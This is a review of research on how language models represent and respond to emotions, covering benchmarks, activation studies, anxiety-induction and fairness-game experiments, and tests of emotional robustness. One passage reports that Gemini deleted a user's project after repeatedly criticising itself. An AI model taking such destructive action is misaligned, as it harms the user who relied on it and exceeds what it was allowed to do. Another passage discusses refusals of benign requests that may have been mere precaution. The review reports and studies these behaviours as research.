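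Research on analogies offers a way to deal with the first problem. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a source story and two others, one a true analogy and one a false one. It ran each of 18 such sets 100 times. The stories weren't about emotion, but the same format would work for ones that are. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes language models as largely untested at seeing parallels across different episodes.

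### Shared representations of emotion inside models

A model might also represent an emotion similarly regardless of what the text is about. Researchers can check this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied how small models from the Llama, OLMo and Ministral families represent emotion. They used a dataset from Reichman's earlier work, in which neutral sentences were rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion was the main difference between versions. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations, then found the directions in which these averages varied most. Together, these directions form what they call an emotional subspace.

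The next step was to see whether the same structure appeared in text by people. Reichman and colleagues used eight datasets, which included English Reddit comments, Spanish tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they calculated the average position of the texts in a dataset and compared its direction with that of the rewritten sentences:

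**cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

Here, *a* and *b* are the two average positions. A result of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The models' averages were between 0.83 and 0.94, and about as high for other languages as for English.

The results for individual texts were much weaker. A simple classifier trained to identify a text's emotion from its position in the subspace had an average accuracy of only 39% to 47%, though this is better than chance. Averaging many angry texts cancels out much of what each one is about, so the averages can match even when many individual texts don't. The distances between texts also varied across datasets, and in one version of OLMo they were badly distorted in about half of the layers. Reichman and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the directions of the emotions and don't extend it to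 the whole arrangement.

They also showed that the subspace affects what a model does. They trained a small module to shift Llama's activations towards a chosen emotion. With the module, Llama named that emotion for 83% of English texts, up from 9%. Because they trained the module to produce this outcome, the result shows that the subspace can control the label, but not that the model normally uses the subspace to compare situations.

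Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about situations in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories on 100 topics in which a character experienced one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activations that represents the emotion across many topics.

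They then measured how strongly the vectors responded to 12 new messages that described a situation without naming the target emotion. For instance, a message about forgetting a mother's birthday should activate the guilt vector, and one about a dog's death should activate the sadness vector. The vectors generally responded most to the situations that matched them. This is the kind of link Huang and colleagues were looking for, because the same vector responded to different events that share an emotion. However, there was only one message per emotion, and some contained other emotional wording, such as "I feel terrible" at the end of the birthday message.

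Word associations could explain some of these results. Words such as "funeral" and "tears" often appear together, so a system might connect two sad stories without working out what happened in either. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) checks for this by building emotion directions from older word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence around it. It tests these directions on stories written from Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt, after removing nearly 500 texts, most because they named an emotion. Any success with these vectors can't be evidence of understanding a situation.

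Sofroniew and colleagues have one result that word associations don't easily explain. They wrote messages in which only a number changed, such as the dose of Tylenol someone had taken for back pain. The emotion vectors' responses changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

### What a fair test would need

Imagine a test that begins with this story:

*You promised to water your neighbour's plants while she was in hospital. You forgot, and she came home to find them dead.*

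The respondent has to choose which of two other stories would make the protagonist feel most similar:

- *You told your manager that your part of a report was finished. It wasn't, and a colleague stayed until midnight to write it.*
- *You watered your neighbour's plants every day while she was in hospital. The heating failed one night, and she came home to find them dead.*

The story about the report is the better match for the first story. In both, someone relied on you, you let them down, and they suffered as a result, so most people would presumably feel guilty. The other story has the same neighbour, hospital and dead plants as the first, but you did nothing wrong, so you would be more likely to feel sorry for her. A system that matches stories by their words or events would choose the wrong one.

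This example would probably be easy for current models. A useful test would need many harder ones, including stories that arouse similar emotions, such as guilt and shame, because a model could separate guilt from joy by recognizing that only one is unpleasant. It should also include pairs of stories that people consider different, because a model might connect too many situations. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models represent instances of the same emotion as more alike than people do.

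Far more than two people would have to judge each pair, answering the same questions as the model. Where people disagree, there may be no single correct choice, so the test should compare the model's answers with the spread of human answers. The order of the stories should also vary, because Du and colleagues found in early trials that their video model tended to choose whichever clip came last. They had to change the prompt to prevent this.

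This would test whether a model can recognize a connection when asked for one. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether an emotion carries over when no one asks about it. To test that, they could keep their original procedure but replace the trait questionnaires with questions about what the respondent would do next. After reading about the forgotten plants, for example, a respondent could say how willing they would be to help a different neighbour move house that evening. The researchers could then measure how much guilt increases people's willingness to help, if at all, and compare a model's answers with people's.

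## How steady are models' emotional responses under pressure and over time?

If an upsetting message changes how a model answers, the change could also affect its response to the user's next request. Huang and colleagues judge a model's emotional robustness by how little its questionnaire scores change after negative situations.

The researchers concede that this goal conflicts with alignment. A program that answered 3 to every question would be perfectly robust, but it would be unlike people, who react to a death or an insult. The table shows two measures of how much the scores changed in EmotionBench's results. The first adds the average changes in the positive and negative scores, ignoring their direction. The second, which uses corrected guilt figures for Mixtral, subtracts the lowest of the 36 factors' changes in negative score from the highest.

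| Respondent | Total average change | Spread across factors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14.8 | 24.7 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.6 | 20.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 30.1 | 23.3 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 33.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

LLaMA-2-7B is the most robust model on both measures, although it had trouble following the questionnaire's instructions. Huang and colleagues singled out Text-Davinci-003 as less robust, and it ranks ahead of only GPT-4 on the first measure and only LLaMA-3.1-8B on the second. Huang and colleagues may have meant the second measure, since Text-Davinci-003 has the widest spread of the five models in their original 2023 paper.

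One way to resolve the conflict is to ask that a model's scores move no more than people's. GPT-3.5-Turbo appears ideal by this standard only because its total movement happens to be close to people's (15.6 against 15.5). Nearly all of its movement was in the positive score, while two-thirds of people's was in the negative score.

A better solution is to separate the emotional reaction from the behaviour that follows. A nurse can be moved by a patient's story and still measure out the right dose. If robustness means that later behaviour stays sound, a robust model can still react as strongly as a person would. Testing this requires looking at what a model does after reading an emotional text, which a questionnaire alone can't show.

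### Asking for calm and counting refusals

In the first of two small robustness experiments, both with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Huang and colleagues repeated the anger situations with a request to "keep your emotions stable". The positive score fell by 16.7 points with the request and 15.2 without it, while the negative score fell by 3.6 points with it and 2.5 without it. They conclude that the request had a negligible effect.

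The negative score was a poor test of the request because it had fallen even without it, leaving little to reduce. Bullying was the only anger factor that had raised the score, by 4.4 points, and with the request the score fell by 0.6 instead. The request may therefore work when there is a rise to suppress, but this is only one factor out of five. The positive score is better evidence for their conclusion, because it moved 15 points without the request, which left room for a reduction, and slightly further with it.

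In the second experiment, which looked at behaviour, the researchers asked the model to describe twenty demographic groups, such as Asian women and Black gay people, after it had read a situation. They chose ten negative situations that had produced especially high negative scores or low positive ones, and also used positive rewrites of them. The model refused none of the requests when it had read no situation, 12.5% after the positive situations and 29.5% after the negative ones.

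Huang and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign that OpenAI's safeguards detected toxic content, and infer that negative situations make toxic output more likely. Refusals are a weak proxy for toxicity because they contain no toxic description, and a model that wrote something hateful without refusing would score 0%. The model may also have refused as a precaution, because a story about bullying or infidelity followed by a request to describe lesbians could easily look like an attempt to obtain stereotypes.

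The results for the positive situations support this reading. More than a third of the refusals there came from a single story about a partner's behaviour with someone of the same sex, which had been rewritten to be positive but still dealt with a sensitive subject. The researchers say the model's tone became more aggressive after negative situations. That would be more direct evidence, but they didn't measure it. Having people rate the descriptions for hostility would have tested the claim properly.

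### Does anxious text make a model behave worse?

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, tested whether emotional text changes a model's answers to an anxiety questionnaire. They had Text-Davinci-003 write about 100 words on something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a neutral fact it knew. They then put one of these texts before each question. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model's average anxiety score was 2.5 after the anxious texts, 2.0 after the neutral ones and 1.8 after the happy ones.

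Those questions measure anxiety as a trait, which one sad paragraph should hardly change, yet the model's answers clearly changed. The model seems to have answered largely from the text it was given, with no stable description of itself to draw on.

The researchers next had the model play a game with two slot machines, making ten choices per game to win as much as possible. It played 200 games after each of nine texts. It won more after happy texts than after anxious ones because it stuck more often with the machine that had paid better. Its winnings after anxious texts did not differ significantly from those after neutral texts, so the happy texts seem to have helped, with little sign that the anxious ones did harm.

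The finding about bias also weakened when Coda-Forno and colleagues revised their study. The test uses questions about short scenes in which a stereotype suggests one answer. In one scene, a grandson struggles with a taxi app and ignores his grandfather's advice, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The researchers first reported that Text-Davinci-003 gave more biased answers after anxious texts than after happy ones. In the revised version, they tried twelve models and kept the six that answered the anxiety questionnaire consistently. These models were generally least biased with no added text, and neutral texts raised bias about as much as anxious ones did, so much of the effect came from putting any text of this kind before the question.

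A smaller effect remained. In four of the six models, the texts that produced higher anxiety scores also produced more biased answers. GPT-4 and Claude-1 didn't show this link, but that isn't good evidence that they resist the effect, because GPT-4's training data included the bias test and Claude-1's may have. All of these models are now several generations old.

GPT-4's anxiety scores more than doubled, on average, after prompts describing trauma. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave a late-2023 version of the model a questionnaire about current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. It scored 30.8 without a trauma prompt, which counts as low anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of trauma, each about 300 words long, it averaged 67.8. Scores were lowest after the account of a car accident (61.6) and highest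 after one of military trauma (77.2).

The researchers then added a relaxation exercise after the story. The published average anxiety score after relaxation is 44.4, but the 25 individual scores average 45.3. The difference comes from an exercise about a sunset, whose mean is given as 47.6 although its five scores average 52. The corrected average is just above the line between "moderate" and "high" anxiety in people. By either average, relaxation undid about three-fifths of the rise. The most effective exercise was one that GPT had written for chatbots, which brought the average down to 35.6.

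Neutral texts raised the score less than any of the traumatic stories and lowered it less than any of the exercises, so the content mattered as well as the extra length. It is less clear what the score describes. The model reads a first-person account of an attack and is then asked how well "I am tense" applies. It could reasonably answer for the narrator, who is tense during the attack and calmer after a breathing exercise. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the model's anxiety a metaphor.

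They also suggest that relaxation texts could make chatbots safer in mental health care by reducing bias. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it ends with the questionnaire. The suggestion relies on the earlier work on bias, in which GPT-4 was one of the two models whose bias wasn't linked to their anxiety scores. In its announcement of the study, the University of Zurich listed the effect on performance as an open question, along with longer conversations and other models.

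### Paying to punish unfairness

In the anxiety experiments, the emotional text was unrelated to the task that followed. But emotions often arise from the task itself, as when someone sees a person being cheated and decides whether to step in. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied emotions of this kind with a game that economists and psychologists use to measure how willing people are to enforce fairness.

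One player divides 30 points between themselves and another player. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can accept it or spend up to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before and after deciding, the observer rates how pleasant and how intense their feelings are, from −100 to +100. The full project compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated observers. The simulated observers were all produced by four models playing different characters, so the large sample is weak evidence about models in general.

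The table shows how strongly pleasantness ratings were related to punishment when the division was unfair, with the cost held constant. A more negative number means a stronger link between unpleasant feelings and punishment.

| Respondent | Correlation between pleasantness and punishment |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 |
| People | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 |

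Models also punished much more often than people. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing required giving up more points. Models' punishment jumped once the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high as splits became more unequal, and it depended less on how many points they had to give up. Most people would probably not give up several points over a difference of two.

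These correlations don't establish that emotion caused the punishment. A model following the rule "any unequal split is bad and deserves punishment" would give low ratings and punish often, without either causing the other. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which nobody had to report feelings. Both people and models punished less often. The drop was larger than people's for GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models, and about the same for o3-mini.

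Asking models about their feelings seems to change what they do, which matters for anyone who designs a chatbot to discuss emotions. A simpler explanation than an inner state driving the choice is that the model is continuing its own text, and accepting the split would seem inconsistent with the −80 it has just written for its feelings. People may be influenced by their own ratings in a similar way. To check that the ratings had an effect beyond that of an extra task, the researchers had another group of people solve sums on the same grid. People punished more after rating their feelings than after doing the sums, though the difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

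Liu and colleagues found that cost affected the choices of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, more than those of the other two models. Yet the reasoning models' emotion ratings were still the best predictor of their choices, ahead of fairness, which was the best predictor of people's choices. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, but the result is still relevant to robustness because it shows that a model's emotional response can be in the right direction and still affect its choices disproportionately.

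### Distress after repeated rejection

The clearest recent evidence that models' emotional responses can be unstable comes from ordinary requests that go wrong. In 2025, news reports described Google's Gemini calling itself a failure and, in one case, deleting a user's project after repeatedly criticising itself. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) looked systematically for this behaviour in nine models, including Gemini and Google's open model Gemma.

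Researchers gave each of nine models a task and repeatedly rejected its answer, whatever it was. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were questions of fact or opinion, or requests from real users. The rejections were usually neutral, such as "No, that's not right", but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. A Claude model then scored 4,000 replies per model from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. One of the nine models tested was also a Claude model, but when OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rescored a sample of 260 replies, its scores were within one point of the original for 78% of them.

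Over eight attempts at an impossible puzzle, the larger Gemma model reached a score of 5 in more than 70% of conversations, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. A typical Gemma reply at level 6 reads "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and at level 10 the text devolved into capital letters and crying emojis. The Gemini models criticized themselves harshly but stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an occasional "ugh" at most, and GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical.

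The length of the conversation mattered. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 after the first attempt to 5.5 after the eighth. With the requests from real users, no model reached 5 before the third attempt. A test like EmotionBench, which presents one situation and then stops, would miss most of this change.

Soligo and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They took 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, cut them off partway, reworded them and had six models continue them. When the cut came early, before any emotion had appeared, 2% of continuations from Gemma without post-training became highly frustrated, compared with 6% from the post-trained version. For the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo, two other open models, the figure was 0%. The three model families were fairly similar before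 post-training, so the difference seems to come mostly from each developer's post-training. The researchers had no access to the details of that training, so they can't say which part is responsible.

Reassurance helped only partly. When the researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that tricky puzzles were nothing personal, its average frustration score in three-attempt conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more. The effect was stronger than the one Huang and colleagues found when they asked for stability, perhaps because Gemma expressed far more distress to begin with.

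Training worked much better, but not with every method. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies did not reduce its frustration. The researchers then tried direct preference optimization, which shows a model two replies to the same prompt and trains it to favour one. Training on 280 pairs, each with a frustrated reply and a calm one, cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement extended to other questions and to hostile users. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

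The trained model was better at avoiding distress than at recovering from it. When the researchers made it continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. No model they tested recovered consistently. This is a serious limitation if robustness includes returning to normal after a bad moment, as people usually do.

The study has no human comparison, so it is unclear how much frustration would be normal. A person told "wrong" seven times about an unsolvable puzzle would probably be irritated too, and might say so. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their goal of almost no expressed emotion may not be desirable. The low scores for other models therefore show calmness, which may still be far from a human response. Several of the companies involved have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

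**Emotion and accuracy.** The tests with aggressive and sarcastic users measured frustration. Their puzzles had no correct answer, so the tests could not show whether tone makes a model less accurate. Huang and colleagues note that, in older models, a technique called EmotionPrompt (2023) improved performance by adding emotional phrases to the request, while EmotionAttack (2024) used emotional material to impair it. Emotional wording can help or harm depending on its content, but these results don't establish how large either effect is in current models. A direct test would give a model the same solvable problems in a neutral and an angry tone and compare how many it gets right in each.

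### How emotion changes during a conversation

People who report a problem often start out upset and then settle into giving details. *VicSim* (Li, Liu and Huang, 2025) examined whether simulated victims do the same, with the aim of building a simulator to train safety staff at colleges and universities. The study used real chats from 2018 and 2019 in which members of these institutions reported noise, theft, drug use and similar incidents to safety staff.

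For each message, GPT-4 received a summary of the incident and the real conversation so far, and wrote what the person reporting the incident would say next. A separate program labelled the emotion in the real and simulated messages. Real users tended to express negative feelings in roughly the first 40% of a conversation, but the simulated users showed no similar pattern.

VicSim, a version of LLaMA-2 trained on the real chats, followed the course of people's emotions more closely. Its negative feelings were concentrated in the first 60% of the conversation, but it expressed more emotion overall than people did, partly because it wrote longer messages, averaging 17 words compared with about 10. The number of emotional words also rose more steeply with message length than it did for people, whose long messages tended to express feeling in one place and give details in the rest.

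One chat shows how the timing can go wrong. A student complained about a neighbour's singing, and the dispatcher promised to tell the officers straight away. The real student replied "Excellent, thank you", but VicSim's student complained that nobody had come after twenty minutes. The summary of the incident mentioned this wait and the student's frustration, so the emotion fit the story, but the model expressed it at the wrong point.

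This also limits what the comparison can show about how emotions change over time. The model had information about how the incident would develop, which the real person lacked. It also wrote each message as a continuation of the real conversation, so its own earlier outbursts could not build up or fade. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 are old models, and a newer one might time its emotional responses better. A fairer test would reveal events only as they happen and keep the simulated person's earlier messages in the conversation.

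### How feelings vary over a working week

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, come closer to such a test, with more recent models and a longer period. They created 300 fictional employees whose personalities followed published population averages, and had one model write a diary-like account of six working days for each. They then asked 36 other models to read the accounts and rate four states at the end of each day: engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team and how safe the employee felt taking risks in front of colleagues. Thirty-four produced complete results. The four states are feelings about work more than emotions such as anger or guilt.

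On average, the models got the direction right for 84.3% of the known links between personality and these states, such as more conscientious employees being more engaged. Guessing would give about 50%, so this is a good result, but the design may account for part of it. The researchers used the published links to calculate each employee's usual levels from their personality. A model that stayed close to those levels would get many of the directions right without inferring anything from the diary.

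A more revealing test is whether an employee's state changes with the day's events. A heavy workload, for example, might lower someone's engagement below their own average. The models moved the ratings in the expected direction for 72.6% of such links between events and ratings, but the correlations between a day's events and that day's ratings were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published studies of people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that events and ratings have in common, which is about 0.25% for the models and 4% to 49% for people.

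The ratings still varied from day to day. For most models, the split between variation across employees and variation within each employee was roughly the same as in the human data. The size of the day-to-day movement was within about 4% of the human figure in the best case and off by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest Gemma model. Larger models were not reliably better. A model's ratings could therefore rise and fall about as much as people's while having little to do with what had happened that day.

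This is compatible with GPT-4's exaggerated reactions in EmotionBench. EmotionBench measures how far the scores move after one dramatic event, while a correlation measures how consistently the ratings follow many smaller ones. A model could overreact to a bereavement even if its ratings don't reliably follow small changes, such as a slightly busier day.

The weak correlations may also be partly due to the diaries the models rated. Vaid and Whillans found weak correlations across the whole range of models, and changing the instructions made no difference. Random error can't explain them, because a model that rated the same account twice gave almost identical ratings. But all of the models read the same diaries, and if the model that wrote them barely conveyed the effect of each day's events, no reader could have recovered it. Having people rate the same diaries would help to separate these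 explanations. If people's ratings also followed the events only weakly, the problem would lie in the diaries.

The researchers acknowledge that six days is also too short to measure how long a feeling lasts. Someone who has an argument on Monday may still be tense on Tuesday and fine by Thursday. To find out whether models reproduce this, researchers would need several weeks of ratings from real people and a daily record of what happened to them.

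## Do newer models understand emotions as people do?

Newer models are good at predicting the typical emotional judgement, sometimes better than a single person. But their answers vary less than people's, and they give more similar ratings than people do to two situations that make someone feel guilty.

Models rate single words and pictures much as people do. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and four smaller models words and pictures that large groups of people had rated for earlier studies. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, they ran each model twenty times and treated each run as a participant. GPT-4o's average ratings of words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.90 for how pleasant a word was, but 0.79 for arousal, meaning how stirring or calming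 it was. Arousal also had the weakest correlations overall, as low as 0.59 for some models.

These correlations don't measure intensity, which GPT-4 exaggerated in EmotionBench. They also compare averages, which hide how much answers vary. In every comparison, the answers from a model's twenty runs differed less from one another than people's did, even though Ogg and colleagues told the models to use the full range of the scale.

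### Predicting what another person feels

Emotions are harder to judge in a situation than in a word, because they depend on how the person appraises the situation. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on stories built from appraisals, outcomes and emotions. In one story, Amy wants to attend her local state college, believes she can influence the decision, and is rejected. Each question leaves out one element, such as Amy's goal or emotion, and the respondent infers it from the others.

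The researchers wrote 1,280 questions of this kind, based on 20 background stories, and collected about 20 human answers to each. They scored each model by how often it chose the most common human answer, and each person against the majority of the other people.

| What the respondent inferred | Average person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The character's emotion (stories about goals and control) | 64% | 62% |
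| Whether the character felt in control | 73% | 87% |
| The outcome (stories about safety and expectations) | 76% | 89% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 70% | 61% |

Claude's higher scores don't mean that it understood Amy better than people did. Someone who gives an unusual but defensible answer loses a point under this scoring, while a model that always guessed the most common answer would score 100%. Amy is also fictional, so nobody can say what she felt. The emotion that psychological theory predicts is a poor substitute for a correct answer, because in the stories about safety, people's choices agreed with the theory 41% of the time and with each other 69% of the time.

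*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) compares GPT-4's judgements of people's emotions with those of the people themselves and of observers. It uses written descriptions of events, for which the writers recorded their own emotions and other readers recorded what they thought the writers felt. GPT-4's judgements were closer to the readers' than to the writers'. Tak and Gratch suggest that an average observer's view is good enough for many purposes, but that a model used for therapy would have to match the individual's own feelings.

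All of these models are now old. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked 1,000 people in the United States and Britain to describe a recent emotional event, explain how they had interpreted it, rate it on 22 appraisals and choose the emotions they had felt. Five other people then read each of 500 stories and guessed the storyteller's answers. The models did the same task.

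In the table, lower errors and higher match scores are better. The match scores are F1 scores, which rise when a respondent chooses more of the right emotions and fewer wrong ones.

| Respondent | Error in appraisals | Error in intensity of negative emotion | Match on negative emotions | Match on positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.389 | 0.324 | 0.564 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.639 | 0.490 |
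| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.251 | 0.630 | 0.556 |

Both models were closer than the readers to what storytellers reported, except on positive emotions. Models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration. The size of this weakness depends on the averaging method. The table gives the average score per story, but when Sun and colleagues pooled the choices from all the stories, Claude scored 0.535 and the readers 0.525.

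The error scores also favour typical answers. If a storyteller's rating is 3 and two readers guess 2 and 4, each reader is off by one point, but their average is exactly right. Sun and colleagues scored the readers individually, so the models may have had smaller errors partly because their answers lacked the quirks of any one reader. Comparing the models with the average of the five readers would test this.

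The models had most trouble with appraisals of who was accountable, how much control the storyteller had and how certain the situation was. They predicted appraisals better when Sun and colleagues gave them the storyteller's own explanation. Most did worse with explanations they had generated themselves than with none, and GPT-5.2's match on negative emotions fell by 0.10. The generated explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion.

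In contrast, Gandhi and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by about seven percentage points. The stories may explain the difference. Amy's story states most of what matters, so a model only has to combine the details. In a real person's story, the model often has to guess how the person saw the event, and a wrong guess can make its later answers wrong too.

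Sun and colleagues also checked whether models could predict which appraisals readers would disagree about. The rank correlations between predicted and actual disagreement were only −0.06 to 0.20. Giving the models each reader's age, background and personality didn't reliably help. These results cover four smaller open models, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 or Claude would do better.

### How sharply models separate emotions

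Tak and Gratch had already found a sign that GPT-4's judgements separate emotions more clearly than people's do. They asked it to appraise 200 short stories, each written to convey one of 20 emotions. A classifier using ten of these appraisals identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% when it used people's appraisals. But some of the gap must have come from disagreement between people, because many people had rated the stories, while GPT-4 was in effect one rater.

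The October 2026 version of *Too Categorical to be Human* examines this contrast in much more detail, using newer models. Its benchmark, CoRE (Cognitive Representations of Emotions), contains 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions, including anger, boredom, hope and pride. The researchers began with examples from a 1985 psychology study and used GPT-4o to generate more. Eight people then checked that each situation suited its emotion.

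Each prompt names the emotion the respondent felt and asks them to imagine the situation. The respondent then rates 17 appraisals from 1 to 11, including how pleasant and fair the situation was, how much effort it needed and who was responsible. Naming the emotion prevents one respondent from describing anger while another describes sadness.

The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States, each of whom rated 30 situations. They kept 41 after removing those who failed attention checks or skipped too much, so the human figure for each situation averages the ratings of about 3.7 people. The eight models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and each answered every question once.

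Suppose each respondent rates four situations involving guilt and four involving anger, and the only question is how responsible they felt for what happened.

| Respondent | Guilt ratings | Anger ratings | Distance between emotions | Distance within an emotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Model | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

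The distance between guilt and anger is measured by pairing their ratings in order, from lowest to highest, and comparing each pair. For people, the ratings in every pair differ by 4.

The distance within guilt is measured by splitting its four ratings into two halves and comparing them in the same way. People's ratings can be split into 5 and 7 against 9 and 11 (a distance of 4), 5 and 9 against 7 and 11 (2), or 5 and 11 against 7 and 9 (2), which gives an average of about 2.7. The model's guilt ratings are closer together, so its average is 1.3.

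The full calculation does this for all 17 appraisals at once, using a measure called the Wasserstein-2 distance, and averages over 30 random ways of halving each emotion's situations. The result is the separation ratio:

**separation ratio = average distance between emotions ÷ average distance within an emotion**

Before measuring distances, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that each appraisal had the same overall spread for every respondent. A model therefore can't get a high ratio just by choosing more extreme numbers. But because the total spread is fixed, a model that rates guilt situations similarly to one another has more of it left to separate guilt from other emotions, so the two results are not independent.

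The table shows the results and how well a simple classifier could identify the emotion from the 17 ratings. The classifier's score, macro-F1, is the F1 score averaged over the 15 emotions. Guessing would give about 0.07.

| Respondent | Distance between emotions | Distance within an emotion | Separation ratio | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
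| o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 0.73 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 0.80 |

Every model separated the emotions more sharply than people did, and the three newest separated them the most. This was mostly because models' distances within an emotion were 22% to 40% smaller than people's. Their distances between emotions were also 14% to 17% larger.

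People's ratings barely distinguished some emotions from each other. Using these ratings, the classifier mistook half of the disgust situations for contempt and 47% of the shame situations for guilt. Using models' ratings, it made these mistakes 17% and 23% of the time, respectively.

Models and people separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones to a similar degree. They differed most over agency, or who was responsible. In people's ratings, emotions that differ in agency, such as guilt and anger, were hardly further apart than emotions that share it, but every model separated them more. Agency is close to accountability, one of the appraisals that models predicted least accurately in *CAREBench*. One possible explanation is that models rely on a textbook pattern, in which anger is about someone else's fault and guilt is about one's own, while people often depart from it.

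*Too Categorical to be Human* also asked models and people directly which appraisals distinguish one emotion from another, then compared their answers with their ratings of the situations. The average rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.55 for the models, but only 0.06 for people, which is indistinguishable from zero. People's stated ideas about emotions were thus almost unrelated to how they had rated the situations. The paper suggests that people may have little insight into their own judgements, though the small number of answers per pair of emotions (about five) would also weaken any correlation.

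### Could noisy human ratings explain the contrast?

With only about 3.7 ratings per situation, each situation's mean rating is not very precise. Different raters might have shifted it by a point or more, and this random variation makes situations within an emotion look more varied than they are. Agreement between raters was modest, with an intraclass correlation of 0.44, which means that real differences between situations accounted for less than half of the variation in the mean ratings.

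The task may have added to the noise. Participants answered 17 questions about each of 30 situations, for a total of 510 ratings. The typical participant in a pilot study took an hour, or about seven seconds per rating, including the reading.

The researchers tested this objection in two main ways. First, they recalculated the human ratio with fewer raters per situation. The ratio was 1.09 with one rater and 1.29 with all of them. From this trend, they extrapolated to 1.39 for unlimited raters, still well below the lowest model ratio of 1.90.

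They then added random error to the models' ratings, matching its size to the uncertainty in the human averages. This lowered the models' ratios to between 1.51 and 1.80. By this stricter test, noise could account for about three-fifths of the average gap between models and people. All eight models still placed different emotions significantly further apart than people did. Seven also had significantly less spread within an emotion in all five repetitions of the test, and QwQ 32B did in three.

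The added error weakened the classifier results less. With it, the models' macro-F1 scores were between 0.52 and 0.69, and about 73% of the average gap between models and people remained.

The ranking of the models is less certain. After the correction, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from the second-highest separation ratio to the fifth-highest, while Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed first. The newer model from each of these two companies still scored higher than the older one, but by less than 0.1.

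To test whether disagreement between people was only noise, the researchers split each participant's situations into two halves and checked whether the person differed from other raters in the same way in both. The correlation was 0.66, so some of the disagreement seems to come from people's consistent ways of appraising situations. Different people rated different situations, so the variety within guilt also partly reflects who happened to rate each one. A better design would have each participant rate every situation for one emotion. This would be feasible, since no emotion has more than 25 situations and participants already rated 30.

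The models resembled one another more than groups of people did. For each emotion, the researchers compared every pair of models, then did the same with groups of about five people. The average distance was 2.37 between two models and 4.14 between two groups of people. The researchers conclude that models from different companies have converged on similar patterns.

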